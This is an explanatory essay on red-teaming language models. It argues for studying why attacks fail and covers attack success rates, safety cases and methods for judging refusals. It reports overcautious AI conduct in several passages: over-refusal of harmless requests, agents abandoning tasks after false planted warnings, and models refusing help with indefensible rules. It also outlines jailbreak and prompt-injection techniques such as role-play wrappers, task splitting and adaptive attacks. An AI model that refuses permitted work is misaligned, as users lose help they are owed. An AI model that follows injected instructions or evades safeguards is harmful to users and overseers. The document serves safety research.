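# Studying why language models withstand attacks: successful refusals as evidence in adversarial testing

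## What does adversarial testing record, and what does it leave out?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies that release these models want them to withhold certain things, such as working malware, but many people try to get those things anyway. Red-teaming, or adversarial testing, means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave so that its makers find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military, which by the 1960s used "red team" when modelling Soviet behaviour.

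Testers write up the attacks that work, and developers patch what they can. Usually far more attacks fail, but testers record most of these only as part of a total. Researchers could also study what stopped each failed attack and whether the same thing would stop an attack nobody has tried yet. This approach has no founding paper or settled name.

### How a model comes to refuse

Language models are trained in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it, and nothing teaches it to refuse requests. In the second, post-training, developers show it examples of the answers they want and adjust it towards answers that raters score highly. If the examples and scores favour declining a request for malware, the model becomes more likely to decline. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency, with no list of forbidden requests behind it. The model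 may also refuse harmless questions because they contain alarming words, which is usually called over-refusal. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers, calls this "overkill". One of its examples is the question of how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program.

A model need not refuse the same requests from every user. OpenAI trained its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model's refusals more conservative for users the company flags as potentially high-risk. For these users, the model declines a wider range of "dual-use" requests, which could help either a defender or an attacker.

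Developers also surround the model with filters, separate programs that check what goes in, what comes out, or both. These are usually classifiers, models that sort text into categories. An input filter can stop a request before the model answers it, and an output filter can hold back an answer the model has already written. Some filters also check the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has a two-stage filter, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. The first stage scans the activations and passes anything suspicious to a classifier that makes the final decision. In the company's apps, a request that triggers the filter goes to a less capable model and the user gets a notice. Programmers who connect to the model directly get a block by default, with a reason and a category,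 according to the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release.

Filters are designed to err on the side of caution. Anthropic says its classifiers block many harmless requests that fall within a "safety margin" around dangerous ones, and the company made that margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. SC Media reports that Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, complained that the model rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post.

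### From goal to verdict

Attacks on language models take two main forms. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user designs to obtain output the model should withhold. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. A jailbreak can be divided into the payload, which is the harmful request, and the wrapper, which is the text or formatting the attacker puts around it.

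The organisers of an exercise first choose a kind of harm and set out to test whether the system will produce it. They write instructions and recruit attackers, who may be experts, paid crowdworkers or other language models. The attackers send their attempts and save the responses. A judge, which can be a person, a simple rule or another model, then decides which attempts succeeded.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the instructions alone affect the outcome. The team took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of precision, which made 45 versions. An attacking model produced 100 prompts for each version, with an automated method refining them, and the team sent every prompt to five target models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. Another model, Gemini 3.8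 Flash, graded each response on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a success.

The usual summary of such an exercise is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Lin and colleagues write the attack success rate (ASR) using an indicator function that scores each attempt 1 if the model complied and 0 if it did not. The ASR is the average of these scores. Studies differ in how the judge should assign them, so two rates called ASR may measure different things.

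This step discards a good deal of information. In the experiment on instructions, responses that scored one and five both became zero, though the second had come much closer to giving the attacker something usable. The calculation also excluded another 1,688 attempts because the models failed to return a valid response.

The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In one test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, an attacking model can call the target up to 400 times, learns which calls the safeguards blocked, and can rewind the conversation to try another route. If researchers score the whole session as one attempt, a session that succeeds on the 300th call counts as a success, and the calls blocked before then don't affect the rate.

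### Four outcomes

Attack success rates cover harmful requests only. Adding the harmless ones gives four possible outcomes.

| | The model refuses | The model complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | The intended refusal | Harmful compliance; in a red-team exercise, a successful attack |
| **Harmless request** | Over-refusal | Ordinary help |

Developers have to measure both how often a model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first measure and be useless. On Anthropic's standard set of harmful requests, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time when it ran without a system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation). It refused none of the harmless requests. On the consumer site claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions,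 the rate of harmless responses rose to 99.53%, while over-refusal rose only to 0.34%. The increase in over-refusal can be larger. In tests of cybersecurity requests to its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

Responses do not always fit into one category. In one Fable 5.1 test, the model declined to name a drug dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic, which calls its grading deliberately conservative, marked many such responses as failures even when they discouraged drug use.

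### What the word "failed" covers

The table sorts responses by what the model did and doesn't record why. Four terms help here, and one example illustrates most of them. Suppose an attacker uses role-play to disguise a request for a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into giving up a password.

A *failed attack* is any attempt that did not achieve its goal, whatever the reason. If the model goes along with the attacker's story but writes an email too vague to fool anyone, the attack has failed even though no safeguard caused the failure.

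A *refusal* is a response in which the model declines to do all or part of what the user asked. A model can refuse when no one is attacking it, as when it won't explain how to kill a Python process.

A *successful refusal* is narrower than either. The model declines because it detected what was wrong with the request, in this case the phishing email inside the story.

An *incidental failure* is an attack that fails for some reason other than a safeguard. For example, an attacker might write a request in a cipher that the model cannot read and get nonsense back, or plant a prompt injection on a page that the model never opens.

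Some failed attacks fit neither of the last two terms. A filter may block the phishing request before the model answers, so that a safeguard worked but the model didn't refuse anything. Or the model may refuse because the story mentions a gun, and miss the phishing email. A tester who saw only the refusal could easily mistake it for good judgement.

Now take an exercise of 1,000 attempts, of which 50 succeed. The ASR is 5%. The team writes up the 50 successes, with the wrapper, the harmful output and perhaps a proposed fix. The log also holds 950 entries marked "failed". Here are two ways those 950 might break down, with figures invented for illustration:

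| What happened in the 950 failures | Exercise A | Exercise B |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognised the harmful request and declined | 800 | 150 |
| A filter blocked the request | 100 | 100 |
| The model declined for some unrelated reason | 20 | 200 |
| No safeguard was involved | 30 | 500 |

Both exercises produce the same 5% figure. In the second, though, more than half of the failed attacks never tested a safeguard, and some of them might succeed with a better cipher or against a newer model that can read the original cipher. A reader could not tell from the 5% figure or the 50 write-ups which exercise had taken place.

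In a conventional report, failed attacks count only towards the total number of attempts, and some reports omit even that total. The Tech Coalition, in guidance on testing for child-safety risks, points out that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is a very different result from 500 in 10 million.

### Reporting practice since 2024

Feffer and colleagues found in a 2024 review that red-teaming lacked much more than a record of failed attacks. They examined 104 research papers and six exercises on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and concluded that red-teaming was "an unstructured procedure with undefined scope". Some organisers asked about a specific danger, such as national security, while others asked for any harmful behaviour. Crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Two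 of the exercises with experts lasted six or seven months.

Reporting was just as uneven. Only three of the six exercises resulted in public examples of the harmful behaviour found, and only one of those three resulted in a full public set of attacks, which numbered 38,961. All six exercises found problems, but no developer withheld its model as a result. The reviewers proposed that future reports cover at least the resources used, whether the exercise met its own goals, what the developer did in response, and any other relevant evaluations, but they did not include an explanation of why attacks failed.

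Criticism of AI red-teaming continued in 2025. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argued that it had narrowed from an exercise in critical thinking to a search for flaws in individual models. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) compared it with red-teaming in conventional computer security, which has a strong culture of reporting, and found that AI red teams often lacked explicit accountability mechanisms.

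By November 2026 there was far more to review, and Feffer and colleagues gathered 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, to study the instructions given to attackers. Some teams published their instructions in full, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and some mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions. In the study's simulations, the success rate was 21.7% when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a success rate is "uninterpretable" unless the reader knows what the attackers were told to do.

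The Fable 5.1 system card, from September 2026, is detailed by the standards of the 2024 cases, but most of the detail concerns attacks that looked like successes. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce exploits for known software flaws. It reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of all 11 and found that one involved work its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into innocuous-looking pieces; six of those sessions produced no working exploit, and four produced one only with the help of a second, weaker model. The card covers the failed requests in one clause, which says that the safeguards blocked those that stated the objective. It doesn't specify whether the filter or the model's own refusal stopped them. A second firm, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts,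 and the card reports its finding in one sentence, which describes refusals as "consistently restrictive in cyber tasks".

Other figures from 2026 follow the same pattern. SC Media reports that a public bug bounty, which paid outsiders to look for ways to jailbreak Fable 5, drew about 100,000 attempts and yielded two narrow jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a single percentage cannot show which kinds of attack the newer model refuses more often.

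Developers have some procedures for tracking and assessing successful attacks. OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale, which grades a jailbreak by what it gives an attacker and how easily others could find and use it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that such procedures are still badly inadequate. Many developers offer no way to report a jailbreak, and the standing bounty programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear risks bind participants to secrecy. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts and completions, which would include those from failed attacks. The paper proposes an independent clearinghouse that would publish how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long developers take to fix them, all of which are statistics about attacks that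 worked.

A few reporting proposals cover failed attacks, mostly in passing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists red-teaming transcripts and analyses of how well safeguards work as material a developer might share with outside evaluators, but only at the highest of three access levels. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for documenting evaluations, includes a question about "file-drawer" risks, the danger that evaluators run a test and never report it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED in a series by an international network of AI evaluators, advises withholding from the public any detail that could help someone repeat a jailbreak, while sharing more with developers and trusted institutions. It also recommends that people spot-check model judges, since a model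 that counts refusals can make systematic mistakes.

Failures can also go unreported for reasons other than secrecy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses evaluators who work inside a company and publish a short public summary, and it identifies the summary's contents as a likely source of friction. There may be pressure to leave out a near-miss because it did no harm, even if it exposed an important weakness.

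## What are the arguments for and against studying refusals?

Explaining why an attack failed takes a tester longer than counting the failure, and the explanation might help the next attacker. Whether it is worth doing depends on what developers would learn. Few researchers have addressed this question directly. Most of the relevant research is about related questions, such as how to show that a model is safe enough to release or when a model refuses too much, so anyone who wants the full arguments has to assemble them from that research.

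### Comparing successes with failures

A supporter of the idea could argue as follows:

1. To find out why some attacks work, researchers need to know how those attacks differ from the ones that fail.
2. A collection of successful attacks shows what they have in common, but the failed attacks may have the same things in common.
3. Therefore, researchers need to study the failures too.

In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts, suppose that role-play appeared in 40 of the 50 successful attacks and 760 of the 950 failed ones, or 80% of each group. Role-play then made no difference, since attacks succeeded 5% of the time with or without it. Someone who looked only at the successful attacks could mistake it for the model's weakness.

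Comparing failed attacks with successful ones might reveal nothing, though. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) examined a method that sends many randomly altered versions of a harmful request. Models asked to describe a list of versions that had worked and a list of versions that had not identified no difference between the two. The paper also found no significant relationship between the alterations and the content of the requests. If the successful versions get through by chance, there is no pattern for the comparison to find.

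Still, nobody could have discovered this from the successful versions alone. The result also comes from an attack that relies on random changes, where one would least expect a pattern, and having a model describe some prompts is a crude way to look for one.

Better evidence that contrasts are useful comes from work on agents, language models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small agents to resist prompt injection. They took records of 402 tasks done correctly and planted malicious instructions in the material the agent would read. At each step they had the untrained agent choose an action three times, and sometimes it obeyed the planted instruction. A stronger model then wrote a short explanation that pointed out the injection and compared the correct step with the agent's bad ones, including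 what the bad ones might have led to. The researchers trained the agent on the explanation and the correct step together.

On a standard set of tests, this reduced the ASR from 16.97% to 1.05% for an agent built on the model Qwen3-8B. The team then tried an adaptive attack, in which an attacking model trains against the particular agent it is trying to divert. They also trained versions of the agent with parts of the explanation missing:

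| Training against injections | ASR at the end of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Correct steps only | 60.0% |
| Correct steps, with notes on the user's goal and the injection | 65.0% |
| The same, with a comparison to the agent's own bad steps | 17.0% |

These figures come from only 100 test cases, but the gap is large. Examples of correct behaviour gave the agent no protection against this attacker until its training also included the mistakes it would have made. After the full training, Qwen3-8B completed 51.55% of ordinary tasks, down from 60.82%, while an agent built on a Llama model got better at them.

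Wang and colleagues, however, use "failure" differently, to mean the agent's own lapses, when an attack worked. The correct step in those cases was usually to ignore the injection and carry on with the user's task. Their result supports learning from contrasts but leaves open whether explanations of refusals would add anything. To find out, researchers could give one team of developers a set of successful attacks and another team the same set plus comparable failed attacks, then test both teams' defences on new attacks.

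### Predicting the next attack

Developers care most about attacks that nobody has tried yet, which suggests another argument:

1. A count of refusals describes how the model responded to the attacks in the test.
2. If developers know what caused a refusal, they can work out which other attacks the same cause would stop.
3. Therefore, knowing the cause supports predictions about new attacks that the count alone does not.

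Suppose a model has refused 200 requests for phishing emails. The count would be the same whether the model recognised what the emails were for or reacted to the word "password". But a model that recognised their purpose will probably still refuse when an attacker puts the request inside a new story, while one that reacted to the word may comply if the attacker leaves it out.

The argument slightly understates the value of counting successful attacks. A 5% success rate in testing is a good prediction of the rate after release if future attackers use the same mix of attacks as the testers did. The prediction becomes unreliable when the mix changes, and attackers have good reason to change it.

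A more serious difficulty is that causes may not carry over to new attacks either. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) tested this with probes, small classifiers that were trained to predict from a model's activations whether an attack would succeed. The researchers took ten successful kinds of attack, trained probes on nine and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each kind in turn. Average accuracy on the unfamiliar kind was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing, though a few exceeded 80%. Other experiments, in which the researchers intervened on the features some probes had picked up, suggested that those features did influence the model's behaviour. So an explanation can be correct for the attacks studied and still not help with a new kind.

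So an explanation needs to state its limits. "The model refuses phishing requests because it recognises their purpose" is incomplete until someone has checked which languages and disguises this holds for. The probes are also only one way to look for causes, and the models in that study are now old. In a fair trial, researchers would write down the cause of a group of refusals, predict how the model will respond to a new attack family, and only then run the attacks. The argument would fail if their predictions were no better than a guess based on the earlier success rate.

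### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, and AI companies have started to take an interest. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers and outside researchers are exploring similar documentation for their tests of safeguards.

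*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, comes closer to the question of refusals. Under its approach, developers write a detailed argument for why their protections against misuse are sufficient, identify the assumptions behind it, and have a red team look for flaws in those assumptions. That suggests the following:

1. A safety case has to show that a safeguard will keep working after release.
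2. After release, people will try attacks that the red team did not.
3. To argue that the safeguard will stop those attacks, the developer has to explain why it stopped the earlier ones.
4. Therefore, the developer needs to know the causes of refusals.

The trouble is that Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a detailed safety case that doesn't depend on those causes. They measure effort. Red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they spend getting past the safeguards. The developer then estimates how much that delay would hold up a novice, meaning someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The central equation is:

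P_with(r/Q + E(r)) = P_without(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the novice needs answered, Q is how many they can make per day, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get past the safeguards. P is the chance that the novice causes harm after a given time, with or without the safeguards. For example, suppose a novice needs 200 answers and can get ten a day from an unprotected model, which takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success. The developer estimates how many people would persist that long and uses that number to estimate the remaining risk.

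In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, someone discovers a jailbreak that works on every request. With their example figures, risk takes three months to rise above the acceptable level, so a developer who can respond within one month has time to fix the problem or restrict access.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a safety case must explain every refusal, but the causes of refusals still matter to the example's assumptions. The example assumes that the red team's requests are representative and that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than the ones in use. The developer also avoids training on the red team's prompts, except through routine patching, so that the safeguards don't become fitted to that team's methods. Evidence about why the model refused would help check whether the test results carry over to real use. Clymer and colleagues call the inputs to their own model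 highly uncertain and say the approach is hard to apply where a small number of requests could cause serious harm. In those cases, a developer can't rely on slowing attackers down and has more need to explain why the model refuses.

Explanations may also matter more when a system has several safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes protection through model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. If an attack on such a system fails, perhaps every relevant layer would have stopped it, or only one would. Before changing a layer, a developer needs to know whether the others would still stop the attack.

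One could settle much of this by writing two safety cases for the same model, one based on effort alone and one that also explains the refusals, and seeing which better predicts how long the safeguards last after release.

### What refusals can prove

The oldest objection is a point of logic:

1. One successful attack proves that a model is not fully robust.
2. However many times the model refuses, the next attack might still work.
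3. Therefore, testers should look for successes and not spend their time on refusals.

*Safety Cases* (2024), an earlier work on the same kind of argument, describes a related problem for developers who want to show that a system is incapable of causing harm. Their red team must be as good at finding dangerous strategies as the users will be, but no team is likely to think of everything. For instance, users may connect the model to other software in ways the team never tried.

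The premises are correct, but developers can and must decide whether to release a model, and with which safeguards, without proof of perfect robustness. A single successful attack may not help them much. The two jailbreaks from the public bounty on Fable 5 proved that the safeguards had gaps, but few people would have doubted that. Developers would learn more from knowing how varied the other attempts were and what stopped them.

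Refusals can raise confidence in a safeguard, but how much depends on the attacks. Many defences that did well against static attacks have done badly against adaptive ones. An explanation of why the model refused adds to that confidence only if it also applies to attacks outside the test. Researchers could check this by following safeguards with similar test results for a year after release. If the ones with well-supported explanations held up no better than the others, critics would be right that testers should have spent the time looking for more successful attacks.

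### Weak attackers

A refusal may also reflect badly on the attacker and not well on the model:

1. An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack is poor.
2. Many red-teamers are less skilled than the most capable attackers a model will face.
3. Therefore, a study of refusals may mostly describe how the model handles poor attacks.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the attacker's skill matters. Jailbreaks that experts assembled had a higher average success rate against every model than jailbreaks that a random search assembled from the same pool of techniques. Some of the refusals recorded in the random search would presumably have been successes if an expert had written the attack.

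However, the random search found much the same weak points as the experts did in Grok and Gemini, the two models that were easiest to break. The researchers ranked subject areas by each method's success rate, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. The experts were better at exploiting those weak points.

Unskilled attackers can show reasonably well where a model is weak, even though their results overstate how strong it is. That may not be true of the most robust models, where random attacks succeed too rarely to reveal the weak areas. It would help to give a sample of failed attacks to more skilled testers and see which refusals hold up. If the explanations for the refusals correctly identified those, developers would learn something from them about the model and not only about the first group of testers.

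### Tester time

Red teams have limited time. Developers can usually act on a new jailbreak straight away, whereas an explanation of a refusal may lead to no change. If both take the same time to produce, the team should look for jailbreaks.

If a tester needed five minutes to explain each refusal, explaining 1,000 would take 83 hours, which is longer than Trajectory Labs spent on its whole test of Fable 5.1. The experts in the *AI Security Leaderboard* study seem to have used their time sensibly by concentrating on a small set of effective techniques and leaving out many that had little effect or made an attack less likely to succeed.

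But the experts probably knew what to leave out because they, or others, had seen it fail. A written record would give less experienced testers the same advantage. Testers also don't have to explain every refusal. A random sample of 100 would take a little over eight hours at the same rate, and a model could do the first sorting if people checked its work. In the scheme Clymer and colleagues describe, the hours red-teamers spend on failed attempts already count as evidence, because they contribute to the estimate of how long evasion takes.

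An organisation could test whether studying refusals is worthwhile by splitting a red team in two, giving both halves the same number of hours, and having one half spend a tenth of its time explaining why attacks failed. It could then compare how many serious weaknesses each half found and whether the fixes worked on new attacks.

### Refusals that do harm

Developers who study refusals will want to reproduce the good ones. This leads to a different kind of objection:

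1. Some refusals deny people help that the model should have given.
2. An attacker may even have caused the refusal.
3. Therefore, developers who treat refusals as successes may train models to behave worse.

In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) tested refusals of the second kind, in which an attacker wants the agent to stop working. Xiao planted false warnings in material that agents read while doing office tasks. The warnings claimed that the agent must not proceed, although the official records showed no restriction. Across 51 tasks and three models, Xiao counted how often an agent passed the normal version of a task but failed the version with the false warning.

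With ordinary instructions, Gemini 3 Flash was fooled least often, on 9.8% of tasks. When Xiao added an instruction to put caution first, the figure rose to 86.3%. The model still completed 96% of tasks when there was no warning, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 21.6% to 64.7% and GPT-5.4 from 27.5% to 41.2%, though GPT-5.4 also became worse at the normal tasks, which may account for some of its failures. A tester who only counted refusals would have rated the cautious version of Gemini the safest.

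The wording of the warnings may be part of the cause. In a smaller test, Xiao described a restriction the agents were meant to respect, once in alarming terms and once as plain facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro held back in all seven tasks with the alarming version and in none with the plain one. The effect did not appear for that model in a second set of tasks, which involved publishing documents, so it may depend on the setting.

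Xiao also tried telling agents to check a warning against official records, or against the content itself, before giving up. Gemini then completed 100% of the 15 document tasks with false warnings, up from 13% under the caution-first instruction. DeepSeek also completed 100%, and GPT-5.4 completed 73%. In the publishing tasks, though, all three models still sometimes disclosed confidential information. Xiao also gave the agents labels showing how far to trust each source, and a real system would need a way to authenticate those labels.

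A refusal can be wrong even when nobody is attacking the model. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied requests for help in breaking rules that do not deserve obedience. In one case, a journalist living under an authoritarian government wants to get around its censorship. In others, the rule was unjust, absurd or unfairly applied, or the user had a good reason to break it. The team used a model to generate 1,290 cases, including some with fair rules for comparison, and tested 18 configurations of models available in early 2026 on them.

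When users asked for help breaking indefensible rules, the models failed to help in 75.4% of cases. Some responses were flat refusals, while others offered sympathy or general information that did not help the user break the rule. Many of the cases required knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, but the models also failed to help in 59.6% of the cases that did not. The fairness of the rule had some effect, since the models helped with only 4.2% of requests to break fair rules. Grok 4 helped most often with indefensible rules, at 58.0%, but it also helped people evade fair rules 33.5% of the time.

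Pattison and colleagues call this "blind refusal", but they found that 56.5% of the refusals involving bad rules considered whether the rule deserved obedience. They conclude that models often recognise the problem with a rule and refuse anyway. That conclusion goes somewhat further than the figure supports, because the figure includes responses that sided with the rule, and human reviewers found that the model acting as judge credited responses with this kind of reasoning too readily. A developer might also think it right for a model to decline when it can't check the user's story.

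Even so, both studies pose a serious problem for counting refusals but a smaller one for explaining them. An explanation could show that an agent stopped because of an unverified warning, or that a model never considered whether a rule was fair. It should also separate recognizing the relevant facts from deciding whether to refuse, because a model may notice those facts and still make a poor decision. AgentAbstain, the benchmark on which Xiao built the false-warning tests, contains 263 pairs of tasks in which a small change determines whether the agent should act or hold back. If developers learned from past refusals and their model then held back more often on both tasks in each pair, that would be evidence for the critics' view.

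### Helping the next attacker

The last objection is that explanations of refusals are dual-use:

1. An account of what stopped an attack tells an attacker what to change.
2. An attacker may be able to use the account before the developer has strengthened the safeguard.
3. Therefore, studying refusals could make models less safe.

Xiao acknowledges that the experiments with false warnings could aid misuse. Xiao presents them alongside the verification method and its weaknesses, and plans to coordinate with AgentAbstain's maintainers before any extended release of the altered tasks.

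Attackers can learn from refusals without such papers, however. Automated red-teaming systems already analyse their own failed attacks, as Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *SIR*. Developers who ignored their own records of failed attacks would give up information that attackers can partly collect for themselves. Developers can also study refusals without publishing their findings, so the objection applies much more strongly to publication than to the research.

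An attacker can see a refusal, but often can't tell whether a filter or the model was responsible, or what triggered it. The risk of revealing this probably depends on the safeguard. If a filter blocks requests because of one particular word, anyone who learns this can avoid the word. An attacker gains much less from learning that a model recognises phishing emails in many forms. Explanations of fragile safeguards are therefore likely to be the most dangerous to publish, though these are also the safeguards that developers most need to find.

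Researchers could privately measure how the benefits compare with the risks. They could give the same explanations of refusals to a red team and to the developers of a safeguard, then record how much the attackers improve before the developers change the safeguard and how much of that improvement remains afterwards.

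## When does a response count as a refusal?

Testers have to identify refusals before they can study them. Few teams have time to read every response, so most use software for at least the first sorting. Teams can sort responses with lists of phrases, trained classifiers, general-purpose language models acting as judges, or human raters. All four methods make mistakes, so some responses are mislabeled before anyone has asked why the model refused.

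### Phrase lists

The easiest method is to search each response for wording typical of refusals. The list in *SLDR* (2026), a paper on protecting models from malicious retraining, has six entries, including "cannot", "sorry" and "it's important to". A response that contains any of them counts as a refusal, so a working phishing email would qualify if it included the line "we are sorry for the inconvenience". The method can also miscount harmless answers. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a reply to a medical question that opened with "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort" and went on to give advice.

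Lists of phrases also miss refusals. For *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biological risks, two people labelled 200 responses from 32 models and settled on 94 refusals. A standard list of 31 phrases missed 41 of those, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. The search pattern in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) at first missed refusals with a curly apostrophe because it included only the straight one.

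It is hard to predict whether a list of phrases will count too many refusals or too few. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, checked their patterns on 200 responses to students who were defending computer networks in a competition. The patterns marked 50% as refusals, while the majority of three human raters marked 35%. One pattern matched the words "could be used for", which can easily appear in a helpful answer. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) used a list that matched only the opening of a response and counted too few refusals. By that list, one version of the model LLaDA refused 53.5% of unsafe requests, compared with 97.5% according to a trained classifier.

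### Classifiers and model judges

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise a refusal that uses none of the usual phrases. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of 450 responses, and the WildGuard classifier on 96.3%. The gap was wider in the biological-risk study, where a phrase list was right 77.5% of the time, a classifier trained on refusals 90.0%, and the general-purpose model GPT-4o 94.0%. The researchers chose the classifier over GPT-4o because they had about 20,000 responses to sort and could run the classifier on their own hardware for almost nothing.

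Some classifiers detect harm rather than refusal, and researchers can go wrong by treating the two as the same. A refusal and a helpful answer to a harmless question are both safe, so a harm classifier may not distinguish them. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), the harm classifier Llama Guard 3 usually gave lower over-refusal figures than phrase matching did.

Model judges also sometimes refuse to judge. The judge in *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) declined 34 of 800 items, and a native speaker on the team had to label them. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), one judge's safety filter returned an empty answer with no error message. The researchers tried again with shorter excerpts and recorded any remaining blanks as missing. If a program treated blanks as "no harm found", it would count some of the worst responses as refusals.

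### Human raters

Researchers check all these tools against human raters, who don't fully agree with each other either. The two raters in the biological-risk study gave the same label to 90.5% of responses before they discussed the rest. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) compared a panel of automated judges with three human raters on 50 responses. The panel disagreed with the human majority on five responses, and the humans had split two to one on all five. The panel agreed with the humans on all 39 responses where they were unanimous.

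In the *There Is More to Refusal* comparison, most of the responses that raters disagreed on were partial compliance, in which the model gave some of what the user wanted. The raters had less trouble understanding these responses than deciding what counts as a refusal.

### How red-teaming studies define success

Researchers often don't write their own definition of a harmful response. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, selected from 433 search results in June 2025. Two team members coded each paper's definition of harmfulness and its method of judging. Of the 76 papers, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 took a definition from earlier work, 18 left it to the model that judged the responses, and 23 gave none. To judge responses, 39 papers used classifiers,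 35 used model judges, 14 used phrase matching and 13 used human raters, with many papers using more than one method.

To find out how much this matters, the team ran eight of these evaluators on identical responses. They put 520 harmful requests to two older Llama models, using an attack that adds a machine-generated string to each request. The first author then labelled all 1,040 responses by hand and found 48 successes. Four of the evaluators erred in quite different ways:

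| Evaluator | Successes missed (of 48) | Failures counted as successes (of 992) |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

OpenAI's moderation tool evaluates only the response, and it flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. For the newer model, Llama 3, the tool wrongly flagged 34 responses, and phrase matching identified 32 of them as refusals. The HarmBench classifier missed a different group of responses, mainly fake news and fake reviews.

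These errors were large enough to change which model looked more vulnerable. According to the human labels, the attack worked about equally often on Llama 2 (4.2% of requests) and Llama 3 (5.0%). The HarmBench classifier gave rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the gap from OpenAI's tool was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. With one judge that scored responses from 1 to 5, the overall rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 or higher counted as a success and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

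The human labels come from one person, who may not be able to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false. Wan and colleagues therefore treat them as a reference point rather than the truth. Still, all eight evaluators rejected the same 918 responses and accepted the same ten. They disagreed on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes, so a tester with little time could reasonably focus on the responses where cheap evaluators disagree.

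### How accurate are the specialised evaluators?

Evaluators designed for jailbreaks do better, at least on some tests. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them on two sets of human-labeled responses. The first set has 400 responses, including refusals. The second has 330 and no refusals, which makes it harder. Five of the six evaluators need a general-purpose model, and Mu ran them all on the same "uncensored" version of Qwen, which was less likely to refuse the task.

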